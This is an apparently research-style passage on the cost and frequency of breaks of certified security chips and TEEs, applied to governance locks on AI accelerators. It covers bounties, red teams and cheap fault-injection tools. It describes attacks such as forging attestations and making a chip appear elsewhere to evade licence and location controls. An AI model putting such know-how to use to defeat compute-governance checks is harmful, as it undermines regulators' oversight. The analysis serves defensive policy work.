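**ROCA.** In 2017 researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and their colleagues showed that another part of Infineon's library generated RSA keys with a recognisable pattern. RSA is a widely used method for encryption and signatures, and its security depends on how hard it is to work out a private key from the public one. *Lessons learned from blackbox analyses of software and hardware cryptographic implementations* (Švenda, 2025) estimates that this would take about 6.4 quadrillion processor-years for an ordinary 2,048-bit key, but 140 processor-years for an Infineon key.

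At an assumed three cents per processor-hour, 140 processor-years would cost about $37,000. The attacker works from the public key, which is meant to be public, and never has to touch the chip. Švenda estimates that the flaw affected one to two billion chips, including those in a quarter or more of the world's TPMs and in the identity cards of several European countries.

ROCA is also an exception to the rule that attacks on mathematical flaws are cheap to repeat. At the assumed price, breaking 10,000 governed chips would cost about $370 million if each had its own weak key, compared with $37,000 if they all shared one.

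**TPM-Fail.** In 2019 an academic team found that the time several TPMs took to sign varied slightly with secret values. One of them, an STMicroelectronics chip, had a FIPS 140-2 certificate and a 2018 Common Criteria certificate. The attacker needs thousands of signatures but no laboratory, so c is close to zero for an owner who can run software on the machine. The researchers named one affected Common Criteria certificate, and Janovsky and colleagues later found six certificates that matched the vulnerable firmware.

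Google's Titan security key contained a chip from the Dutch company NXP. In 2021 Roche and others extracted a secret key from the chip by measuring its radio emissions. The attack took about ten hours with the device and required more careful measurements than EUCLEAK did. The flawed library had been in certified products since 2010.

The team searched public certification reports for products with similar chips so that they could find a card to practise on. The reports are meant to inform buyers, but they also helped the team choose what to buy, and the attack would have taken longer if the reports had been secret.

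Christopher Tarnovsky, a reverse engineer, presented an invasive attack on an Infineon security chip at the Black Hat conference in 2010. After about six months of work, he could read secrets from the chip by tapping its internal wiring. Infineon replied that it had known such attacks were possible, but that they took too much skill to threaten many users.

That reply is reasonable for a bank card, but for a governed chip it leaves out the cost of breaking a second chip or a hundredth. The case suggests that one very skilled person can complete the first invasive break of a certified chip in months. It is much weaker evidence about a large accelerator, where the attacker might have to alter circuits without ruining the chip.

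Mike Bond and Richard Clayton, researchers at the University of Cambridge, extracted keys from the IBM 4758 card in 2001 without getting past its Level 4 enclosure. They used a weakness in the commands that IBM's banking software accepted from the bank's own computers. An insider with the right permissions needed under half an hour with the card. A board costing about $1,000 then recovered the keys in about two days. IBM later revised the software.

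The FIPS certificate remained accurate because it covered only the hardware and basic software, but the bank's keys were still at risk. An estimate of the cost of breaking a Level 4 device has to include the cheapest attack through its software, which in this case was thousands of times cheaper than a laboratory programme costing millions.

### Why did evaluators miss these flaws?

#### Too little time and too few fresh searches

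In EUCLEAK, ROCA and TPM-Fail, the faulty code was part of the cryptography, which is a security chip's core function. Švenda explains why evaluators miss such flaws by comparing their resources with those of academics. Evaluation laboratories have design documents, specialised equipment and extensive experience, but he says a typical evaluation lasts four weeks, which is too short for creative ideas. (Three people working for four weeks would roughly match the three person-months in ENISA's guidance.) Academics seldom have the design documents, but they can spend years on a problem and test many products at once. The ROCA work grew out of a study of more than 60 million key pairs from 22 software libraries and 16 types of smartcard.

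A state that had stolen the design could combine all these advantages.

Laboratories may also have a financial reason not to search thoroughly. Vendors pay them, which Janovsky and colleagues see as a conflict of interest, and a laboratory that fails too many products may lose customers. The certification body is supposed to correct for this, but Švenda notes that it does not test products itself.

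The 80 evaluations also amounted to far fewer than 80 independent searches, because many covered new versions of chips that had already passed. For example, BSI reused some results from the previous evaluation for its July 2025 certificate. Janovsky and colleagues say that the same laboratory usually carries out the later evaluations, and a laboratory that overlooked something the first time could easily overlook it again. Two evaluations of a governed chip by rival laboratories might be more useful than ten by the same laboratory.

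#### Tests that look for the wrong thing

A laboratory can also miss leaks that it tests for. *A Systematic Appraisal of Side Channel Evaluation Strategies* (Azouaoui, Bellizia and colleagues) describes an encryption program that the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI published with several layers of protection. Preliminary tests showed no leak in up to 100,000 measurements. Two researchers then used fewer than 2,000 measurements, on equipment worth a few thousand euros, to narrow the key down to about four billion candidates, which is few enough for an ordinary computer to try.

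The researchers had the source code and knew the program's secret random values while preparing the attack, which would have been substantially harder without that knowledge. But Azouaoui and colleagues think evaluators should start from this worst case and then work out how much more effort the attack would take without each advantage. They criticise the side-channel testing in FIPS 140-3 for being too easy to pass. For some kinds of encryption, it checks for statistical signs of a leak instead of attempting an attack.

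Their approach would suit governed chips well, because it would show how much of a chip's security depends on keeping the design secret.

#### Attacks that nobody knew about

Sometimes the attack technique is new. For this reason, BSI limits certificates to five years and recommends reassessing a product regularly, for instance every year, if other products build on it.

New attacks can be hard to tell from missed flaws. Researchers have published timing attacks on smartcards since 1996, so a laboratory in 2010 should have been suspicious of code that ran at varying speeds. But Roche knows of no earlier side-channel attack on the particular calculation that Infineon used, and a 2020 paper described that calculation as safe, to the best of its authors' knowledge. EUCLEAK was therefore partly a new attack and partly a missed flaw. The same is probably true of the Titan attack, which came more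 than a decade after the library's certificate.

Certification can also slow improvement after an attack becomes known. Švenda says that makers fix clear bugs but tend to leave out better protections that are not strictly necessary, because a change means paying for another evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues put the cost of certification at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, which is several times what Roche's equipment cost.

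#### Flaws outside the certified scope

The IBM 4758 is the clearest example of a failure outside the certified scope, but vendors still benefit from narrow scopes. Janovsky and colleagues mention a certified network camera whose evaluation assumed that attackers could not connect a malicious device to the local network. The laboratory probably never tested the camera's network connection, then, though many buyers would expect an attack there.

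The same can happen after certification. The team studied 25 updates to certified products, each involving a vulnerability disclosed after the original certificate. Several updates dismissed a vulnerability as outside the certified scope and gave the reasons only in a confidential report. One kept a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the instructions to keep it switched off.

Instructions of that kind offer little protection on a governed chip, whose owner may be looking for just such a feature.

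#### Parts that pass on their flaws

Most certified products contain other certified products. A passport chip may run one company's software on another company's silicon with a third company's cryptographic library, and a flaw in any of them can affect the whole product. Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024) reports that the company's iShield Key 1 login token inherited the EUCLEAK flaw. Feitian says that its current products are unaffected, and NinjaLab explains that these products use Feitian's own library on Infineon's chips.

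Tracing such flaws can take months. In June 2017, EU countries received a memo about two products with the weakness later called ROCA. Estonia's identity cards had it too, but the government learned this only in early September, shortly before an election in which people could vote online with the cards. The memo did not name Infineon, and Estonia's card contained a different certified chip from the ones in the memo, though they shared the library. Janovsky and colleagues counted 16 certificates directly linked to ROCA and another 119 that referred to those 16.

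Combining two sound parts can also produce a weak product. In 2019 researchers from Masaryk University found a group of timing flaws that they named Minerva. One affected product was the Athena IDProtect smartcard, which held Common Criteria and FIPS certificates. The card's library offered both protected functions and faster, unprotected ones, and its documentation explained the difference. The card's developers had apparently used the unprotected ones by mistake. An attacker could therefore extract a private key in 20 to 30 minutes.

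An AI accelerator with a security block bought from a supplier would carry the same risk. Even if the block had an excellent certificate, the chipmaker could connect it in a way the block's evaluators had warned against. A regulator would need an evaluation of the finished accelerator, including the firmware that controls what the block signs or permits.

### Do certified chips fail less often than others?

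Certified products have plausibly held up well, but the available data are not enough to establish this. Janovsky and colleagues matched 5,356 active and archived Common Criteria certificates against the main US database of known vulnerabilities. They found at least one listed vulnerability for 5% of the active certificates and 7% of the archived ones. These are minimum figures, because the database is incomplete and the matching was deliberately cautious.

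Products that passed tougher evaluations, meaning those with a higher AVA_VAN level, tended to have somewhat less severe vulnerabilities but hardly fewer of them. The correlation with AVA_VAN level was −0.34 for severity and −0.08 for the number of vulnerabilities, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 would be none.

This mildly supports certification, but the study has two large gaps. It had no comparison group of uncertified products. It also left smartcards, the products most like a governed chip's security block, out of these statistics because their makers rarely report flaws to the database. The team found only two distinct vulnerabilities for all smartcards, ROCA and the Titan flaw. The correlation also doesn't show that tougher evaluations caused the difference, since companies that pay for them may be more careful.

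Uncertified products provide some evidence as well. Švenda's group tested more than 25 hardware wallets, the small devices that hold cryptocurrency keys. It collected up to 100,000 signatures and found no biased random numbers and no revealing differences in timing. Some of the makers had paid for security audits but had no Common Criteria or FIPS certificate. Švenda partly credits good open-source code that any maker can copy. The tests did not include laboratory attacks on the chips, so the wallets may be much weaker against an owner with an oscilloscope.

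#### Which breaks become public?

The published breaks are a skewed sample. Of the 26 that Švenda lists from 1996 to 2025, academics working without companies found 16, independent security firms found five, and makers found three on their own. Evaluation laboratories appear only twice, both times with a partner. Academics want publications and small firms want publicity, while laboratories and makers usually keep their results to themselves. The list also leaves out Tarnovsky's attack and the attack on the IBM 4758.

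The public record is biased in both directions. It omits the flaws that laboratories presumably catch before a product goes on sale, and nobody writes a paper about a chip that resisted attack for two years. But it also omits the breaks that states keep secret. Dividing the number of known breaks by the number of certified chips would therefore not give a useful failure rate.

Published severity ratings also need adjusting for governed chips. Swissbit rates EUCLEAK a moderate 4.9 out of 10 and stresses that the attacker must have the token and specialised equipment. Needing the token justifies a lower rating for a login token, whose owner would notice if it disappeared, but not for a governed chip, whose owner may be the attacker. The Titan attack and EUCLEAK required physical access, while ROCA and TPM-Fail did not.

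#### Has anyone failed to break a hardware security module?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an expert who says the security community has broken every hardware security module it has managed to get hold of. These modules, which include IBM's cards, are the closest existing products to the sealed enclosures that some researchers want for AI chips.

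The statement is hard to check, and it seems to conflict with Petrie and Aarne's finding that nobody has publicly broken the current Level 4 devices from IBM and Private Machines. Both could be true if independent researchers have rarely had access to those devices. The expert also doesn't distinguish between breaking through an enclosure and bypassing it. Bond and Clayton bypassed one, and a software flaw might likewise let the owner of a governed chip switch off its usage licence without breaching the enclosure.

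If the expert is even roughly right, regulators should expect someone to break any governed chip that is worth the trouble.

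## Can bounties and red teams put a price on a break?

Certificates give no figure for F, and published breaks rarely include one. One way to get a figure is to offer money for a working attack and see whether anyone claims the money. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed this as a way to compare products. He defines a system's "cost to break" as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. For a governed chip, that is roughly F for the attacker who can break it most cheaply.

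Suppose a company pays $50,000 for a working attack on a rival's product. Schechter argues that a criminal could have bought the same attack at the same price, so the cost to break the rival's product is at most $50,000. To show that its own product is stronger, the company offers $50,000 for every new vulnerability, fixes each one, and waits for the reports to stop. Anyone who could find another flaw for less would profit by reporting it, so the cost to break the company's product should now be at least $50,000.

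A fixed reward can waste money if many flaws are cheap to find. Schechter therefore suggests starting with a low reward and raising it over time. The tester with the lowest costs can't wait for a much higher reward, because the tester with the next-lowest costs would claim it first.

### What a claimed or unclaimed prize means

A claimed prize is good evidence that somebody can break the product and was willing to do it for about that sum. The real cost may be higher, since researchers also work for reputation and may use equipment their employer already owns.

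An unclaimed prize is much weaker evidence. Schechter's lower bound assumes that everyone who could win knows about the prize, is allowed to enter, accepts the terms and expects to be paid. If a contest pays $20,000 to a single winner, a team that thinks it has a one-in-four chance of winning should spend no more than $5,000 on trying. The prize could then go unclaimed even if the attack cost only $6,000.

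Schechter also qualifies his argument in a footnote, saying that a system that costs $1,000 to break might be strong enough to protect $100, provided the attacker can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts. An owner with 10,000 governed chips can spread it over all of them. Even a perfect market price for the first break would leave c unknown.

### The first RP2350 challenge

Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small computers, has run two public contests on its RP2350, a microcontroller that sells for about a dollar. The chip runs only software signed with the right key and has detectors for the voltage disturbances used in fault injection. Two well-known hardware hackers, Thomas Roth and Colin O'Flynn, helped test the chip before launch, according to Raspberry Pi's *Can you hack our new chip*.

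The first contest began in August 2024 and offered $10,000 for reading a secret number out of the chip's permanent memory. A month later nobody had claimed the money, so the company doubled it and extended the deadline to the end of the year. The lack of a winner in the first month may have had little to do with the chip's security. One reader of Raspberry Pi's *30,000 badges and still no hack?* commented that he hadn't been able to buy a board in the United States until the previous week.

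The rules allowed one entry per person and one prize, with three judges choosing the winner (Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge at DEF CON 2024* (2024)). But Raspberry Pi received four valid entries and paid the full $20,000 for each. It had also commissioned Hextree, Roth's company, to attack the chip outside the contest, to ensure some useful results by January 2025 (Tom's Hardware's *Raspberry Pi's RP2350 Hacking Challenge results announced* (2025)). Hextree found a fifth attack.

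| Attacker | Kind of attack | Reported effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | Voltage fault | Not stated | Re-enabled debugging and read the secret |
| Marius Muench | Voltage fault | Several months | Ran unsigned code, which could read the secret |
| Kévin Courdesses | Laser fault | Home-built rig on a limited budget | Ran unsigned code |
| IOActive, a team of five | Ion-beam imaging of the memory | "Significant expense" | Read bits in combined pairs, not individually |
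| Hextree (commissioned) | Electromagnetic fault | Not stated | Read protected memory |

All five attacks needed physical access to the chip. The table also shows that a contest may reveal little about cost. *USENIX WOOT’25 Artifact Appendix* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) lists the type of equipment for each attack but no prices. Muench called his entry a "multi-month project". Three months of full-time work at $300,000 a year would cost $75,000, nearly four times the prize, though he may have worked on it only part-time.

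The best information about cost came from the maker. In *Security through transparency*, Raspberry Pi said it had lowered its estimates of how well its detectors work, how hard it is to inject several faults reliably, and how expensive and complex laser attacks are. The company had overestimated what an attacker would need even though it had the full design and had already worked with outside specialists.

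#### What the maker changed

A revised chip, the A4, went on sale in July 2025. It fixed four of the five weaknesses and added new defences to the boot code. The company stopped making the original version and withdrew unsold stock, but it had already sold more than half a million boards containing the chip (Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*). The A4 still has the weakness that IOActive found, which is in the memory itself, and the company promised guidance on storing secrets in a safer form.

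The A4 lasted about a year before an outside team at Ledger, a hardware wallet maker, broke it. *Shoot on (Core)Sight* (Plin, 2026) describes how the team used a laser to switch debugging back on and recovered a test secret from memory. The setup cost about $250,000, more than twelve times the contest prize. No prize was available for this attack, because the first contest had closed and the second covered only side-channel attacks.

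Plin's paper comes closer than the contest entries to separating F from c. Mapping the chip took about 11 hours of imaging for each of five comparisons, plus the laser scans. After calibration, the laser could restore debugging access in as little as five seconds. But those five seconds are a small part of c, because someone must first expose the back of each chip, which is destructive work. Plin tested only one chip, so the paper doesn't show how much of the calibration would carry over to the next.

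The A4 may have raised the cost of a laser attack from a hobbyist's budget to $250,000, but Plin didn't set out to find the cheapest method. *Fraktal Unveils a Low-Cost Open Source Raspberry Pi Pico-Powered Laser Fault Injection* describes a laser rig that costs $550 or less to build.

### Fifteen months without a winner

Raspberry Pi's second contest, which opened on 29 July 2025, is a good test of how much we can infer from an unclaimed prize. It offered $20,000 for a side-channel attack on the chip's hardened version of AES, the encryption method that protects its firmware. This time, only the first successful entrant could win.

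Raspberry Pi's second RP2350 hacking challenge was supposed to last three months. When nobody had won by then, the company extended it to the end of 2025 (Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 hacking challenge 2* (2025)), and later to 31 October 2026. In February 2026 it also made the task easier by switching off the features that randomise the order and timing of the computation, but it left the prize at $20,000 (Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2026)). Attacking a weakened target can show which layer of defence matters, but it doesn't show what breaking the full product would cost.

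Tattikota and Immler (2026), in *Side-Channel Analysis of the RP2350 Challenge 2*, offer an explanation other than the chip's strength for the year without a winner. The researchers, at Oregon State University, began work in August 2026 and had extracted key material from the easier version by November. They typically needed about 1.1 million measurements, which would take a little over five hours to collect at their equipment's rate of 59 per second.

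Tattikota and Immler didn't enter. In September the organisers told them that a winner would have to hand over all the software used in the attack, a condition missing from the public rules. The two refused, partly because they would have had no control over how the organisers distributed it. They also say the prize was below normal industry rates for the analysis, or even for a licence for commercial side-channel software. After the deadline, the organisers told them that several entries had arrived.

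The attack was therefore possible for a two-person university team, and the terms and the price help explain why it didn't produce a claim. The result is still some evidence of the code's quality, because Tattikota and Immler say it resists standard attacks well, and they needed many attempts to get good measurements. They expect their method to work on the full version with some extra processing, but they haven't shown this.

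### What phone and exploit-broker prices cover

Rewards for phone exploits are much larger. In October 2025 Apple raised its top reward to $2 million, for a chain of exploits comparable to those in commercial spyware. Brokers, who buy exploits and resell them mainly to governments, have advertised higher prices. Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone exploit chain in 2024, and the Russian broker Operation Zero offered up to $20 million for phone exploits in 2023.

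A maker's bounty pays for a report that lets the maker fix the flaw. A broker pays for an attack that works reliably on current models, and usually wants exclusive rights, because the attack loses most of its value once the maker learns of it. Neither price measures what the work cost. RAND's objection to pricing a Chrome exploit applies to both.

Broker prices would be especially misleading for attacks on hardware. Buyers pay a lot for a phone exploit that works over the internet because they can use it on many targets at almost no extra cost. An attack that needs laboratory work on each device is less useful to them. Its price might be low because the cost per device (c) is high, even if the fixed cost of developing it (F) was enormous.

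Bounties for protected hardware have been smaller. In its first price list, in 2016, Apple offered $100,000 for extracting data protected by the Secure Enclave, the part of its chips that guards keys. Since 2024 it has offered up to $1 million for a remote takeover of Private Cloud Compute, the servers where it runs AI models for its customers. That is probably the closest bounty to one on an AI accelerator, but it is meant for attacks by outsiders seeking users' data, not by an owner trying to remove a lock.

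Bounty terms matter for hardware wallets as well. In 2018 Bitfi offered $250,000 to anyone who could take the coins from a specially prepared wallet. Researchers gained control of the device's software, but the company said this didn't meet the bounty's conditions.

### Paying people whether or not they succeed

A red team is a group hired to attack a product. Its members are paid even if they fail, so they don't have to weigh their chance of winning. If they do fail, the sponsor learns more than it would from an unclaimed prize, because it knows that skilled people tried and for how long.

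The sponsor can also give the team design documents and open samples, which makes it a reasonable stand-in for a state that has stolen the design. Laboratories get similar access under Common Criteria, but only for about three person-months of work. Ten specialists working for a year would do forty times as much and, at $300,000 each, would cost $3 million.

A report of the result should include the budget, time, level of access and outcome, as in "Ten specialists with the full design, 20 accelerators and $5 million failed to unlock a chip in twelve months." This would not show that the chip costs more than $5 million to break, because a different team might have succeeded, or the same team might have needed only another month.

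If the team succeeds, its contract should require it to repeat the attack on new chips, which would give a cost per unlocked chip that no certificate or ordinary bounty provides. Suppose the team unlocks 16 of 20 new chips in eight days, ruins the other four, and spends $40,000 on labour and machine time. At $30,000 per chip, the ruined chips add $120,000, bringing the total to $160,000, so c is $10,000 per unlocked chip.

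Hextree's work on the RP2350 was a small programme of this kind, and found an attack that no contest entrant had reported. But Raspberry Pi's announcement doesn't give Hextree's budget or hours, so the result can't be used to estimate a cost. NCC Group's attempt to reproduce EUCLEAK is easier to interpret because its time limit, starting point and outcome are known.

Red teams have some of the same problems as evaluation laboratories. A chipmaker that pays for a test may choose an undemanding team, limit what the team can test or keep a bad result private. A regulator could reduce these risks by choosing the team, paying it and receiving the report directly.

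### A state does not collect the prize

Schechter's lower bound depends on attackers preferring the reward to their other options. A state that wants computing power would gain more by using the flaw than by reporting it. If it has 10,000 locked chips and each is worth an extra $10,000 to it unlocked, a cheap way to unlock them is worth up to $100 million. Reporting the flaw for $2 million would also warn the regulator and prompt the chipmaker to fix the next version.

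Contest rules exclude some of the relevant people. The first RP2350 challenge barred residents of Russia, Iran, North Korea and several other places, as well as anyone under sanctions or export restrictions. It didn't bar residents of China, but a similar contest for an export-controlled accelerator might have to. Specialists who do secret work for any government are unlikely to enter.

An unclaimed bounty is therefore almost no evidence about whether a state has broken the chip. If someone does claim it, that is strong evidence that a state could break the chip, because a state can presumably do whatever a small university team can. Red teams are somewhat more informative about states, since a government could staff one from its own intelligence agencies, but that team would still be testing against the methods that one country knows about.

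### What prize would be informative?

In the earlier example of a state attack, the first break cost $200 million. Raspberry Pi's $20,000 reward is one ten-thousandth of that, and Apple's $2 million reward is 1%. A sponsor would have to offer $800 million to persuade a team with a one-in-four chance of winning to spend $200 million.

Confirming that F is that high would take an implausibly large prize. A much smaller one could show that F is lower, and could test whether a chip resists the few trusted employees that a cheating company might rely on. As a rough illustration, five specialists for a year would cost $1.5 million, equipment $1 million and 20 accelerators $600,000, for a total of $3.1 million. A team that expected an even chance of winning would need a prize of $6.2 million to break even. If the sponsor lent the equipment and supplied the chips, $3 million would be enough.

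Free chips matter more for accelerators than they did for the RP2350, because ruining ten accelerators would cost a contestant $300,000, compared with about $11 for ten RP2350s. The prize should require the winner to unlock a batch of fresh chips and keep them running a real workload, so that the contest measures both c and F. Schechter's rising reward would suit this contest well and might start at $100,000. The contest should take place before the chips go on sale in large numbers, while the maker can still correct the silicon.

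No chipmaker or government appears to have announced a bounty or red-team programme for governed AI chips in 2025 or 2026. The design goals don't yet set a target for one either. Petrie and Aarne suggest rough limits on the burden their system may place on developers, such as 1–2% extra cost in typical cases and 5% if regulations require it, but they give no corresponding figure for resisting attacks. A programme could start with location checks, since they are the only one of the three mechanisms with working software to attack. A sponsor could pay anyone who made a chip appear to be in a different city.

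## How fast do estimates of attack cost go out of date?

Some estimates of attack cost have become badly wrong within a few years. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2019) looked for equipment that could record the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. One suitable analyser cost $170,000 to buy, and two others rented for $6,500 and $8,000 a month. By 2025, another team could record the traffic of newer, faster memory with equipment costing less than $1,000.

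*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes Lee and colleagues' older figure as "vastly overestimated". Chuang's team used second-hand logic analysers, which were cheap because they were outdated, so part of the drop in cost came from tools losing value as they aged. Another part came from an error in the original estimate, because Lee and colleagues had priced commercial equipment and hadn't looked for the cheapest way to do the job.

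The belief that these attacks were expensive had reassured people. Chuang and colleagues cite Secret Network, a blockchain project, as arguing that the attacks require costly hardware. The researchers then used their own equipment to obtain the master key that all of the network's validators share.

### Three attacks on server memory

The targets were trusted execution environments (TEEs), features of Intel and AMD server processors that encrypt a program's data in memory so even the machine's operator can't read it. The processor also signs a statement, called an attestation, about what software it is running. A governed chip that reports its location or usage would rely on similar signed statements.

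Researchers disclosed three attacks on TEEs in September and October 2025. Each requires someone to put a small circuit board between the processor and its memory.

| Attack | Hardware cost | Reported time | Memory type | What it defeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Not stated | DDR4 | Memory protection in Intel SGX and AMD SEV |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Under 45 minutes | DDR4 | Intel SGX, by extracting an attestation key |
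| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | About 15 minutes | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, by extracting an attestation key, and AMD SEV-SNP, by extracting signing keys |

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, which KU Leuven says leaves no trace. Intel and AMD fixed the same team's 2024 attack with software updates, but Battering RAM exploits the hardware. The times for the other two attacks come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual.

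With the key from one Intel machine, Chuang and colleagues could sign false attestations for any other. One forged statement had nonsensical contents and still passed at Intel's highest trust level. c is therefore close to zero until someone stops trusting the stolen key. A stricter verifier could accept each key from only one server, so an attacker would have to extract a key from every server. For 10,000 accelerators in 1,250 servers, at 15 minutes per server, that would take one technician about 313 hours, or eight working weeks, plus the time to fit the equipment.

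The attack also affected Nvidia's confidential computing, which extends this kind of protection to AI accelerators. The team presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as its own, and passed the check while running workloads with no TEE protection. This didn't require breaking into the Nvidia chip. The owner of a governed chip might try something similar, presenting an attestation from a chip in an approved building as if it came from a chip somewhere else.

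#### Why the makers won't fix it

In its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel says the research "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement" on physical attacks of this type. AMD takes the same position, and neither company plans a fix, according to SC Media. Intel has also told the researchers that it can't change the memory encryption through a processor update, so the weakness will last as long as the hardware does.

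Intel's memory encryption for servers always turns the same data at the same memory location into the same scrambled output, so an observer can recognise repeats. This weakness comes from a design trade-off. Intel's earlier design for personal computers avoided it but could protect only 512 megabytes, whereas the server version protects up to a terabyte. Designers of AI accelerators, which also move huge amounts of data, could face a similar choice.

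The companies' position makes sense for a cloud server, where guards and cameras keep strangers away from the machines. It doesn't help with a governed chip, because the person who controls the building may be the attacker. Some blockchain projects now check that a server is in a trusted data centre, or accept only processors known to be in secure places, but these remedies have the same limitation. For a governed chip, a location check would be circular if it depended on the key the attacker had extracted.

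An AI accelerator like the H100 has no memory slot where an attacker could insert a cheap board, because its main memory is inside the same package as its processor. But the server's ordinary processor does have such slots, so a governance scheme that trusts it to report on the accelerators would be vulnerable to the same attack.

### Which tools have become cheap?

Other attack tools show a similar gap between professional equipment and cheaper substitutes. *SoK* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists prices for fault injection. *EM-Fault It Yourself* (2022) gives the cost of a home-built electromagnetic set-up for desktop and server hardware, and O'Flynn (2023) published a much simpler design. *Hackers hope to democratize laser-based processor hacking*, from Tom's Hardware, compares laser equipment. *Evaluation of Low-Cost Thermal Laser Stimulation for Data Extraction and Key Readout* (2020)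 compares a professional microscope, of the kind chipmakers use to find defects, with a cheaper one that can also read data from a chip's memory.

| Tool | Professional version | Cheaper version | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage or clock fault injection | $600 | $50 | 2025 | Liu and colleagues |
| Electromagnetic fault injection | Over €20,000 | About €7,000 | 2022 | *EM-Fault It Yourself* |
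| Electromagnetic fault injection, basic tool | Not given | Under $50 | 2023 | O'Flynn |
| Laser fault injection | Up to $150,000 | Under $500 | 2024 | Tom's Hardware |
| Laser microscope for reading memory | $500,000 to $1 million | About $100,000 | 2020 | *Evaluation of Low-Cost Thermal Laser Stimulation for Data Extraction and Key Readout* |
| Ion-beam microscope for editing circuits | Over €200,000 | €10,000 to €200,000 | 2025 | ENISA |

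Fault injection has become cheap, and even specialists can be slow to notice. Liu and colleagues put the low end of prices for electromagnetic tools at $4,000, two years after O'Flynn had published a design for one that cost under $50.

Cheap laser attacks date back to 2002, when the first laser fault attack used a $30 second-hand flashgun and an $8 laser pointer, though it caused only random faults. At the other extreme, researchers have used a million-dollar X-ray beam to change a single transistor. High prices mostly pay for precision, and the recent designs offer more of it for a few hundred dollars. But they don't replace the best equipment for every job. Ledger's 2026 laser attack on the revised RP2350 used a set-up worth about $250,000.

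Tools for measuring power use and radio emissions were already within a university's budget. The basic equipment for EUCLEAK cost about €10,000 in 2024, at the bottom of ENISA's price band for such workstations. Access to knowledge and samples also improved, according to Švenda. Around 2000, outside researchers had no cards to practise on and no mature open-source tools. Between about 2010 and 2017, they could get some cards in small quantities, and an open-source community grew around measurement kits such as ChipWhisperer.

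Circuit-editing microscopes, which use a focused beam of ions to cut or add connections inside a chip, have not become cheap in the same way. Some low-end models now cost less than €200,000, but ENISA says that running one takes extensive expertise even when the attack is simple and well documented. An attacker who can rent a machine avoids the purchase price but still needs a skilled operator.

#### What a cheap tool leaves unchanged

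A cheap tool may be slower or less reliable. The cheaper laser microscope took 43 minutes to scan a small chip's memory, while the professional one took 7. Liu and colleagues list success rates of 1.4% for voltage or clock faults, about 2% for electromagnetic faults and nearly 100% for lasers. These rates come from separate experiments on different targets, so they are only a rough guide. At a 1.4% success rate, an attacker needs about 71 attempts on average, which hardly matters if each attempt takes a second and doesn't damage the chip.

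Cheap tools matter most in attacks on a fleet, because the attacker can buy many of them. A hundred laser stations would cost $15 million at $150,000 each, but $50,000 at $500 each. Running them all at once could sharply reduce the time to break the fleet. But a laser attack still requires someone to remove the chip's protective covering, which Liu and colleagues call expensive and labour-intensive, and this part of c doesn't fall when the laser gets cheaper. An electromagnetic attack avoids that step, so cheap electromagnetic tools may be the greater threat to a large fleet.

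### What AI does to the first break

AI can reduce the skilled work of finding an attack, which makes up much of F. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that would resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review before Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found the attack, which effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs, roughly what an expert on $300,000 a year earns in four months.

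Halving a scheme's key strength halves the exponent in the number of steps needed to break it. A scheme that took 2^128 steps to break would then take 2^64, about 18 billion billion times fewer. That doesn't necessarily make forgery practical, and nobody had deployed HAWK. Its designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). A chipmaker that had built HAWK into the circuits that check usage licences could not have withdrawn it from chips already sold.

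The $100,000 is the cost of one successful project, whereas F also includes the cost of failed ones. If nine out of ten such projects found nothing, each discovery would cost about $1 million, which would still be small for a state and for many companies.

Machine learning also helps with physical attacks. Švenda dates a boom in deep-learning methods for side-channel analysis to 2016 and 2017. Liu and colleagues describe machine-learning tools that find the right settings for a clock fault, which otherwise takes an exhaustive search. They also describe automated equipment that works out where to place an electromagnetic probe. These tools mainly save an expert's time before the first successful attack.

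The earlier 22-point attack took an expert six weeks. If AI let a proficient engineer find the same attack in under a week, the identification score would fall from 13 to 7. Exploitation would still score 9, so the total would fall from 22 to 16, and the same chip would meet only AVA_VAN.2 instead of AVA_VAN.3.

The effect on a large fleet would be smaller. In the earlier example, the first break cost $200 million (F) and each of the 100,000 chips cost a further $3,000 (c), for an average of $5,000 per chip. If AI cut F by three-quarters, the average would fall to $3,500. It could not go below $3,000 unless c also fell. The larger danger is that AI finds a different attack, such as one that exploits a software flaw, makes the laboratory work unnecessary and brings c close to zero.

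#### AI on the defending side

Designers can use the same tools to remove flaws before an attacker finds them. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases it first had to fix bugs it found. This kind of proof used to take a lot of work. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years.

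Boot code would be a good place to use these proofs, because it is short and nobody can patch it once it is in the silicon. The flaw in the Nintendo Switch's boot code was a memory error, a kind of mistake a proof can rule out. But each proof covers only a stated property. One of Anthropic's examples shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size, but it doesn't show that the library does everything its users want.

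A software proof also holds only if the processor carries out its instructions correctly, and fault injection makes it carry them out incorrectly. The voltage attack on the Xbox One could therefore work even against boot code with a perfect proof. As proofs remove the cheap software attacks, attackers might have to do more physical work on each chip, which would raise c.

An attacker can also try again with every new AI model for as long as the chip is worth unlocking, whereas the designer can check the chip only with the models available before manufacture.

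### Do newer chips cost more to attack?

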